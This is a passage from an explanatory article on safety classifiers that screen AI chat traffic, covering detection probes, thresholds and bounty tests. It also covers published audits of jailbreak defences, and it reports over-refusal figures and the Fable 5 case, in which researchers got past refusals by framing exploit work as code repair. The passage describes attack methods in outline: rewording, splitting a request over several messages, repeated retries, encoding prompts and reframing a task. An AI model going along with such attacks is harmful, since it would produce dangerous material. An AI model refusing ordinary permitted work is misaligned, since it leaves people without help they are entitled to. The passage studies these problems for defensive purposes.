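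A more recent probe handles harmless openings by using more detailed labels. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, divided long conversations with Beam, a Reflection AI model, into separate requests, actions and explanations and had a language model label each piece. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe trained on these labels scored 0.90 at identifying harmful requests, while the same design trained on one label per conversation scored 0.64. But the single labels worked slightly better for detecting whether a conversation contained anything harmful (0.96 against 0.95). Detailed labels therefore seem most useful when the system must locate the harm, for instance to let the model continue after a refusal.

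Alfano and colleagues also measured the overhead of running a probe in a working service. When their probe shared a chip with the model, output fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip cut the loss to 0.6% but required five chips instead of four. Their probe keeps a running memory of the conversation and is more elaborate than Anthropic's, so these figures may not apply to Anthropic's probe. Even so, they suggest that counting arithmetic operations understates the overhead, because the service must also wait for a score before it releases each token.

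### Combining the two scores

When the probe's score passes its threshold, the exchange goes to a separate exchange classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both logits:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. If the classifier also gives a positive logit, such as 4, the final score is 2.90, or about 95%.

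The low-compute probe gets more than half the weight, even after the better classifier has read the exchange, because the two make different mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues had each system rank the test attacks by how harmful they looked, the rankings from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those from two separate classifiers. The probe is therefore more likely than another classifier of the same kind to catch an attack that the classifier misses. The researchers chose the best weights on the same attacks they used to measure success, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Equal weights did almost as well, though, so the exact numbers probably matter little.

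The probe uses almost no computation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier. If that classifier again uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the average is 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. This is in line with the saving Anthropic measured. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version on the model it guarded.

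### Where to set the threshold

Developers set a threshold score at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Developers usually first decide how many wrongful refusals they can accept, then choose the threshold that catches the most attacks within that limit.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the 2025 classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding limits on three sets of harmless requests. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. For the exchange classifiers, Anthropic aimed for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat.

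Google's system, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model for a decision. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Google treated false alarms on ordinary traffic as the most serious errors when it chose the thresholds. In Anthropic's production system, the probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't block one until the second classifier has read it. The probe's score has a weight of 0.55, so a very high score can still override the classifier's.

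Small changes in the threshold can greatly affect how much harmful content a classifier catches. When Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a calibration set, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in new conversations. With a 1% limit, it caught only 65%. A general-purpose language model caught 72.7% with the 5% limit.

The chosen rate also applies only to text like that used to set the threshold, so a company can get a very different refusal rate on other traffic. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a set of ordinary coding work, but about 19% in a small sample from the security company Gray Swan. A company may also set the threshold low to leave a safety margin, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026).

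### How well the four systems did

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, counting computation relative to a version with separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate input and output classifiers** | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
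| **Exchange classifier** | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| **Two-stage cascade** | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| **Probe with second classifier** | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate has improved less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The company reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% now, but the drop is only about a third when measured against its own later implementation of the 2025 design, which had a rate of 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it, and its main advantage is that it uses less compute.

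Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the systems and look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most prohibited requests in a domain. The top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon, and could not tell which answers were wrong.

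The testers had eight target questions about such weapons. For each question, a language model wrote a checklist based on answers from a model without safeguards. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a serious vulnerability.

Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. It did not work on all eight questions, so it must have worked on six or seven. In the system with separate classifiers, four of the 13 vulnerabilities worked on all eight questions, and testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one vulnerability that worked on all eight, which took 100 hours to find.

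### What the test can't establish

The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the rate for separate classifiers, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier instead of two, and about four in the final system instead of one, but differences of that size could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. This is better evidence that reading the prompt and the answer together helps, but it is little evidence of which of the three systems is the most secure.

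Anthropic also changed the test before using it on the cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with their checklists, and raised the top reward. The practice questions and larger reward should make vulnerabilities easier to find, which would make the later systems look worse than they are. The new questions could have shifted the results in either direction, because questions can differ greatly in difficulty. In the 2025 tests, Sharma and colleagues found that more than 30 reported attacks succeeded on the easiest of ten questions and four on the hardest.

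A rate per thousand queries also depends on the testers' habits, since someone who submits thousands of near-identical attempts lowers the rate without making the system safer. The checklists can also overrate long answers. Many of the best-scoring answers in the 2025 tests were very long, and Sharma and colleagues believe they were much less useful than their scores implied.

The bounty programme's most serious limit is that it attracted only some of the people who might attack the system. No participant found a jailbreak that made the cascade answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak shows that the system was too hard for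 those participants at the reward offered, and a better-equipped attacker may still get through.

Automated attacks have since become much stronger. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the human entries in bounties on three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. Across eight questions for each generation, the attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The figures in the table come from human testers, so they probably overstate how long these systems would resist attack today.

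Bugs in the surrounding software can also undermine a classifier that works correctly. One attack in the 2025 tests appeared universal until Anthropic found that a bug had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of the 10 million exchanges in a month are harmful. If the classifier flags 0.05% of all exchanges, or 5,000, and catches 90 of the harmful ones, the other 4,910 flags are false alarms.

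| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful exchanges** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Harmless exchanges** | 4,910 | 9,994,990 | 9,999,900 |
| **All exchanges** | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

The system blocks 90% of harmful exchanges and only 0.049% of harmless ones. But only 1.8% of the exchanges it blocks (90 of 5,000) are harmful.

Catching more attacks would hardly change the share of flags that are correct. If the system caught all 100 harmful exchanges and still flagged 5,000 in total, 2% of the flags would be correct. If it caught 90, it could wrongly flag only 90 harmless exchanges, or about one in 111,000, for half the flags to be correct.

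A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user. Stopping one answer may be reasonable, but if each flag came from a different account, banning every flagged account would remove about 55 innocent users for every attacker. Repeated flags are stronger evidence, but not as strong as they seem, because an innocent person can trigger the same mistake many times. If false alarms were random, someone with 20 exchanges a day would trigger one about every 100 days. In practice, they are more common for people who ask about chemistry, where Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals. A toxicologist could trigger several in a week, while the customer asking about the sofa would probably never trigger one.

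## Why do jailbreaks still get past the checks?

A provider that lowers its classifier's blocking threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more legitimate requests, such as those from toxicologists, so every classifier in service lets some prohibited requests through. These misses are rare and accidental in ordinary traffic, but attackers look for them and can reuse the ones that work. They can reword a request, spread it over several messages, try again after a refusal, or exploit the difference in ability between a small filter and the large model it guards.

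### The same request in different words

Other checks besides word lists also miss reworded requests. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tested six defences that people can add to a model they run on their own computers. Three have mathematical guarantees that hold under stated conditions, and the other three are supported only by test results. The audit ran all six on six downloadable models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, and collected 13,800 records.

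Developers built most of these defences when the best-known automated attacks added a string of odd characters to a harmful request. Such strings are easy to spot and stop working if a few characters change. The auditors wanted to know whether the defences' guarantees also cover attacks by meaning, which use fluent text and contain no odd string to remove. Before looking at any results, they wrote down the condition each defence depends on and the pattern they expected if attacks by meaning did not meet it.

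SmoothLLM, for example, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes by the majority of the results. If α is the chance that the changes break the attack in one copy, the chance that the vote over N copies stops the attack is

P = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), where t runs from N/2 (rounded up) to N

The auditors took a vote across ten copies of the prompt, each with a few letters changed. If α, the chance that these changes stop the attack in any one copy, is 80%, the vote stops the attack more than 99% of the time. At 30%, it does so 15% of the time, and at 2%, less than once in a million attempts. The mathematics is sound, but α is close to zero for attacks that rely on meaning, because a few wrong letters hardly ever change what a passage means.

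The guarantee for Erase-and-Check has a similar gap. This defence deletes text from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. The method works if the attack is a short addition at the end. The auditors tried deleting 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt, and the attack success rate was 13.16% at all three settings.

| Defence | What it does | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
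| **None** | Leaves the model to refuse by itself | 13.3% |
| **SmoothLLM** | Changes random characters in ten copies | 15.2% |
| **Erase-and-Check** | Deletes text from the end and filters the rest | 13.2% |
| **Self-Denoised Smoothing** | Hides 30% of the text and has the model restore it | 10.7% |
| **Semantic Smoothing** | Rewrites the prompt seven times, keeping its meaning | 16.0% |
| **Perplexity filtering** | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | 11.5% |

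The sixth defence monitors whole conversations, so its results are not comparable with the others'. The two defences that restore or rewrite the prompt try to preserve its meaning, which is what carries the attack in these jailbreaks. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Its developers had warned that it would miss attacks written by people.

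The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 answered 56.

The auditors also conclude, on weaker evidence, that defences can make a model less safe, because the success rate rose in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. Five of those rises occurred under Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, which are designed only to block prompts and so should not make a model answer more of them. These five were probably random variation between runs. The largest rise, from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so one such result among 30 comparisons is unsurprising.

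Large providers can argue that their classifiers, such as Anthropic's, are trained on reworded examples to detect meaning. This should work much better than looking for odd characters, though no one can list every wording a classifier hasn't seen. Some disguises also make the model's answers worse, and so less useful to the attacker.

### When no single message is harmful

A user can also divide a prohibited request into messages that are each acceptable. The audit's sixth defence, a conversation monitor, is meant to catch this. It scores every message and keeps a running total:

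G(i) = max(0, G(i − 1) + ℓ(i))

Here ℓ(i) is positive if message i looks more like part of an attack than part of an ordinary conversation, and negative if it looks more ordinary. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 5 and each message scores 2, the third message triggers the alarm. Four messages that score −0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.6 leave G at 0.7 and raise no alarm, even if together they amount to a request for a weapon. The rule is the fastest possible in a precise mathematical sense, but only if attack messages score above zero on average.

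The auditors ran 6,000 conversations of four messages each, and 2,526 (42%) ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor flagged only 12% of the successful jailbreaks, compared with 15% of the other conversations. Multi-message attacks succeeded 75.7% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts, and 5% of the time against OLMo 3.1, from the Allen Institute.

The 12% is probably a poor guide to what a good monitor could do. The tested monitor's developers had not specified how to add up the scores, so the auditors chose a rule. The auditors also scored half of the conversations with a keyword list and half with a language model, and reported only the combined result. They did not run the same conversations without the monitor, so no one can tell how many attacks it prevented. The developers had reported a 93% success rate on their own test, where the individual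 messages were more suspicious.

Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness in commercial models from 2024 and 2025. One automated attack succeeded at least 91% of the time against four older models but no more than 5% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. An attack spread over several messages succeeded against those three models 53%, 35.5% and 25% of the time, respectively. Xu and colleagues suggest that safety training uses mostly short, single exchanges and so prepares models poorly for long conversations.

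A provider can judge the conversation as a whole, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, but it has to rely on later review to connect messages spread over several conversations or accounts.

Even the complete text of a prompt sometimes doesn't show whether the sender is an attacker, because security teams and attackers can ask for the same exploit in the same words. If 100 people send such a request and two of them are attackers, blocking them all produces 98 false positives, and letting them all through produces two false negatives. A better text classifier would not change this, so only information from outside the prompt, such as account vetting, can help.

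### The attacker can try again

A filter has to stop every attempt, because an attacker may need only one success. Most published tests miss this because they try each prompt on a fixed list only once. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured how much difference further attempts make. They first ran 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, once each against two small downloadable models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then gave a language model acting as an automated attacker up to ten attempts at each request.

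Three defences were tested in both settings. The self-reminder follows the user's message with a note about the model's safety obligations, and spotlighting marks the user's message as data. The layered defence does both, then has the model review its answer, separately from the conversation, before the user sees it.

| Defence | Qwen, one attempt | Qwen, up to ten | Llama, one attempt | Llama, up to ten |
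|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| **Self-reminder** | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| **Spotlighting** | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| **Layered** | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

A deployer who relied on the one-attempt results could easily choose the wrong defence. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting looked equally good after one attempt, but after ten, attackers had beaten spotlighting almost twice as often as the self-reminder.

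The attacker gained most of its advantage from making more attempts and little from studying the replies. In a sample of 100 requests on Qwen, it beat the layered defence 48 times when it could read the replies and 41 times when it was told only that it had failed. The sample is too small to reliably distinguish these two results. Making refusals less informative would therefore probably do little to stop a persistent attacker.

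Retrying evidently helps much more with some requests than with others, so the success rate for one attempt can't simply be scaled up to ten or a hundred. If each attempt against the layered defence on Qwen had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 64% of the time (1 − 0.903^10), but the measured figure was 45%. The same calculation for Llama gives 34%, compared with a measured 11.7%.

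The layered defence originally had an input gate, a classifier that selected which prompts to protect. Bayoumi and colleagues included it to spare harmless requests the side effects of the other measures. But the gate classified 116 of the 300 harmful requests (39%) as safe and sent them to the model with no defence. Those requests succeeded about four times as often as the ones the gate flagged. They accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that design, so even perfect protection for the flagged requests would have prevented only the other 27%.

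Bayoumi and colleagues therefore removed the gate and applied the defence to every request, which led to more refusals of harmless requests. On 250 safe prompts from XSTest, the set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, wrongful refusals rose from 9.6% for the undefended model to 19.6% for the final design on Qwen, and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Any system with a first stage that uses little compute faces the same trade-off, which is why Anthropic set the first threshold of its cascade low.

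Reviewing the model's answer helped more than adding a second input defence. On Qwen, attacks succeeded in one attempt 18.3% of the time against the two input defences combined, only two percentage points less than against spotlighting alone. Adding the review cut the rate to 9.7%. Both input defences rely on the model to keep following an instruction while it reads the attacker's text, and attackers tended to beat them on the same requests. The review works only if the model can recognize its own harmful output, which may be why the layered defence worked so much better on Llama than on Qwen.

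These are small models from 2024, and today's commercial systems are much harder to attack. Ten attempts is also a small number. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) gave attackers far more computation and adapted the attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most developers had reported rates near zero. Against Spotlighting, the success rate rose from about 1% on a fixed test to more than 95% with the adapted attacks.

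Four of the 12 defences were separate filters, including Google's Model Armor. The automated attack beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The tests were somewhat unfavourable to the filters, because the attack program received each filter's confidence score, which chat users would not normally see. They also tested prompt injection, so the rates may differ for jailbreaks. But the two defences aimed at jailbreaks, a specially tuned safety instruction and a form of extra training, fared no better, with attacks succeeding 98% and 100% of the time. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition, and together they succeeded in every scenario tested, often with little information about the system.

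Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately did not measure how hard it was to break. They counted a defence as broken whether it fell in a minute or after a day of work on a cluster of specialized chips. That difference could be important to a company deciding whether to install a filter.

### A small filter guarding a large model

A provider runs its filter on every request, so the filter has to use much less computation than the model. As a result, the filter may fail to interpret a prompt that the model can interpret.

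Xu and colleagues measured a filter's protection as the fraction by which it reduces the attack success rate, ν = (α − α_d) / α, where α is the rate without the filter and α_d the rate with it. They tested Meta's Llama Guard as a filter for Llama-3-8B against 13 kinds of attack. ν was 100% for two kinds and 0% for two others, which used fluent prompts written by another language model.

Size explains only part of this. Xu and colleagues also tested Hidden State Guard, which examines a language model's internal state as it processes a prompt. It used less than half as much memory as Llama Guard and did much better, with a ν above 96% for 11 of the 13 attacks on both models it guarded. The exceptions were attacks spread over several messages and requests in other languages. A language model's internal state therefore seems to contain evidence of harm that a classifier of similar size can miss.

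An attacker can widen the gap by encoding a prompt so that the model can decode it but the filter can't. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts and two older filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plain prompts and 66% to 88% of the encoded ones, depending on the encoding. Google's ShieldGemma, a smaller filter, let through 79% of the plain prompts and 78% to 92% of the encoded ones. These rates count prompts that passed the filter, whether or not a model would have answered them.

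Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes research in which encoded prompts obtained forbidden answers from Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The article attributes the attack's success to input filters too weak to decode the prompts. But Ball and colleagues, whose work inspired the attack, describe it as a failure of the models' safety training. If they are right, the models decoded the requests and answered anyway, and a stronger input filter would have fixed only part of the problem.

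### What the impossibility proof covers

Ball and her colleagues also have a theoretical argument that no filter much weaker than its model can be completely reliable. They first made it in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). The argument depends on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996 that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. Making a puzzle is quick.

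The standard version uses repeated squaring:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who knows only n and r has to square r t times, taking the remainder each time. Each squaring uses the result of the one before, so extra computers do not help. The person who made the puzzle knows p and q and can first reduce the huge exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

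For example, if p = 3 and q = 11, then n is 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20. With r = 2 and t = 10, an outsider starts with 2, squares it ten times modulo 33, and gets 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 20, takes the remainder of 4, and gets 2^4 = 16 right away. Real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits so that nobody can work out p and q from n.

The proof assumes that outsiders have no shortcut. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers have relied on similar assumptions for decades. A large quantum computer could break the version based on squaring, though researchers have built other versions that might resist one.

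Under that assumption, the theorem applies to any source G of innocent prompts that is varied enough. For each such G, there exist a model M′ and a source G′ of disguised harmful prompts such that M′ gives harmful answers to prompts from G′, and no filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish prompts from G′ from prompts from G. This is because the harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. If such a filter blocks 0.1% of innocent prompts, it will also block about 0.1% of the harmful ones, so it works about as well as blocking prompts at random.

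Ball and colleagues proved that such a model exists, which is a much weaker claim than that all models are like this. They designed M′ for the proof, with a special mode that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. They have not proved that Claude or GPT-6 has any such mode. The theorem also doesn't give a success rate for ordinary jailbreaks or imply that a filter can't recognize the ones people use. Quanta's "always" therefore goes further than the proof.

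Ball and colleagues answer that one bad model is enough, because an outside body that imposes a filter can't inspect the model behind it and needs a filter that works for all models. This is a good argument for a regulator that doesn't trust the model, but a weaker one for a provider that trained the model itself and can study how it behaves. They also point out that real security flaws have looked contrived before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a weakness that experts had considered theoretical.

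The theorem also applies only to filters that have no access to the model's internals, so it doesn't settle whether a probe like Anthropic's, which reads the model's activations, is safe.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result about checks on the model's answer, which holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. In their proof, the harm shows only after a lot of further computation on the answer. They agree that a filter is easy to build if the harm is easy to recognize in the answer itself. The result therefore matters more for, say, a long business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect than for weapon instructions in plain English.

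The 2025 version adds two theorems in which every practical filter fails, no matter how much stronger it is than the model. Both require a model that holds a secret key and cooperates with the attacker, so they are relevant to a model that someone has deliberately sabotaged and much less relevant to one that its provider is trying to keep safe.

The proof by Ball and colleagues shows that an external filter that uses little computation can't come with a guarantee covering every possible model. They conclude that companies must spend at least as much on safety as on capability, but the proof doesn't support a claim that broad. A provider may accept a filter without that guarantee, especially one that needs as little computation as Anthropic's.

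### What an imperfect filter is worth

Companies that install filters generally accept that a determined expert can get past them. They argue that filters still make jailbreaks slower and more expensive, which stops some attackers and makes others easier to detect.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found weaknesses in every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. But its testers needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, an increase that would turn ten minutes into nearly seven hours. That comparison covers only two models and concerns biological misuse, where companies have concentrated their efforts. AISI reports rising times only for certain models and kinds of request.

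Protection also varies between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that the latest models from some providers take about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others take about five hours. The speaker attributes improvements in protection mainly to effort and investment rather than to more capable models. If so, a provider can't expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

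Several hours of expert work will deter people who have neither the skill nor the patience. Nasr and colleagues, despite breaking every filter they tested, still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. The delay also gives the provider time to act. Suppose each attempt has a probability s of success, and each failure has a probability c of getting the account banned. The probability that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

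P = s / (s + c − s × c)

If s is 1% and c is 5%, P is about 17%, so the attacker needs six accounts on average. If a better filter reduces s to 0.1%, P falls to 2% and the attacker needs about 51. Without bans, the attacker would eventually succeed in either case, so an imperfect filter is more useful when the provider acts on its flags. These numbers are invented, and a real provider could not raise c very far without banning innocent people, since most flags are false alarms.

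If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and publishes it, the next person may need only a minute to use it. But attacks do not always work on other systems. Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and tried each once on Llama behind the same defence, and only 7% worked. Xu and colleagues found that average success rates on new models ranged from 4% to 43%, depending on the kind of attack. A provider that quickly learns of a published jailbreak can also retrain its classifier to block it.

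As automated attackers like Anthropic's improve, expert hours are becoming a less reliable measure of how hard a safeguard is to beat. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per request on a single consumer graphics card, though against much weaker models than commercial ones. Software may need much less time to beat a safeguard that takes a person seven hours, and it can attack many systems at once.

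A filter on a provider's service also has no effect on models that people run themselves. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* sees much less progress in protecting these models, because anyone who can change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can remove its safeguards. In late 2025, AISI estimated that downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best commercial ones. Once a downloadable model can do the same harm as a commercial one, an attacker has little reason to spend seven hours getting past the commercial model's filter.

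## What do stricter checks cost, and what did the Claude Fable 5 case show?

A provider can make jailbreaks harder by lowering its classifier's blocking threshold, but each further reduction usually catches fewer additional attacks and blocks more honest users. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cybersecurity requests are attacks, and a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100.

| Block at or above | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra attack caught |
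|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80** | 60 | 40 | 50 | – |
| **60** | 85 | 15 | 300 | 10 |
| **40** | 95 | 5 | 900 | 60 |
| **20** | 99 | 1 | 1,900 | 250 |

These numbers are invented, but the last column rises for a general reason. The obvious attacks get high scores, and the lower an attack scores, the more it looks like ordinary work.

Where to stop depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a wrongly blocked request. If it is 100 times as bad, the provider should lower the threshold to 40, because each extra attack caught on that step costs only 60 blocked requests, but not to 20. If it is 1,000 times as bad, 20 is the better choice. More generally, if a request has probability p of being harmful and a missed attack is M times as bad as a wrongful block, blocking is worthwhile when

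p × M > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (M + 1)

If M is 1,000, the provider should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, including requests that are 99% likely to be harmless.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that a classifier is deliberately set to block. With this margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

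The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. An attacker who barely gets past the classifier may obtain only harmless material from the margin, which Anthropic considers a minor jailbreak. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unblock one dangerous behaviour, are more serious, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The margin falls mostly in the third.

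| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers were meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| **High-risk dual use** | Authorized mock attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| **Low-risk dual use** | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
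| **Benign** | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

The boundary between the second and third categories depends on what other models can do. If a rival's model can find a certain kind of flaw, Fable's help in finding it counts as less dangerous, even though Fable's answer is the same.

### Lost accuracy and extra tokens

Besides blocking requests, a stricter check can make the model worse at permitted tasks or use more computation. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured all three effects for 11 published defences on six small downloadable models. They used five public test sets covering unsafe requests, safe requests that sound unsafe, ordinary questions, instruction following, and exam questions in maths, health and law. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each model had refused, and the researchers checked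 200 of its judgments by hand.

The table gives results for Mistral-7B, one of the models. Self-Defend has the model examine a request before answering it, and Intention Analysis has it work out the user's goal. The other three defences appeared earlier. Llama Guard here checks the answer, the perplexity filter flags improbable text, and SmoothLLM runs several altered copies of the prompt.

| Defence | Unsafe requests answered | Ordinary questions refused | School maths problems solved | Average tokens written |
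|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 28% | 2.0% | 55% | 436 |
| **Llama Guard** | 25.5% | 2.0% | 55% | 435 |
| **Perplexity filter** | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% | 480 |
| **SmoothLLM** | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% | 2,627 |
| **Intention Analysis** | 14% | 2.8% | 1% | 352 |
| **Self-Defend** | 1% | 67.7% | 1% | 468 |

Self-Defend stopped almost every unsafe request, but it also made Mistral refuse 80.8% of safe questions that merely sound dangerous, compared with 0.4% without the defence. With Intention Analysis, the model rarely refused ordinary questions, but its maths performance collapsed, which a test of refusals alone would have missed.

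The same defence can affect another model very differently, and its effects can also vary by task. With Self-Defend, Llama-3.1-8B still solved 81% of the maths problems and refused only 4.4% of ordinary questions, while the share of unsafe requests it answered fell from 7.5% to 1.5%. But its accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 14%. Llama Guard similarly lowered accuracy on health questions to 15%, without affecting maths.

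Simple rules such as the perplexity filter are a poor default for general assistants, although Zhang and colleagues recommend them as the safest one because they use little computation and preserve accuracy on exams. In the same study, the filter refused 43% to 45% of ordinary questions on all six models and barely reduced the number of unsafe requests answered. The perplexity filter in the audit *Breaking the Assumptions* flagged nothing, so the results probably depend heavily on where each team set the threshold.

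If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as they did for Fable 5 at launch, SmoothLLM would make an average Mistral answer about six times as expensive. Llama Guard would add about 26% to the cost, mainly because the long safety instructions in each check raise the input from 41 tokens to 622. These results probably understate SmoothLLM's benefit, because the unsafe requests were plain questions without the odd strings of characters it was designed to disrupt, but a deployer would still pay for the extra copies on every harmless request.

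All six models are small and were tested only in English. Commercial classifiers can be far more efficient, like Anthropic's probe, which adds about 1% to computation. But a strict commercial classifier can still inconvenience many honest users, as Fable 5's did in June.

### Three days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. At the launch, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty with over 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, but that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. The company warned that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely.

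On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, and that it cited a national security threat but gave no details.

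Late in the afternoon of June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

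### Was it a security risk or routine work?

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Anthropic later added that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

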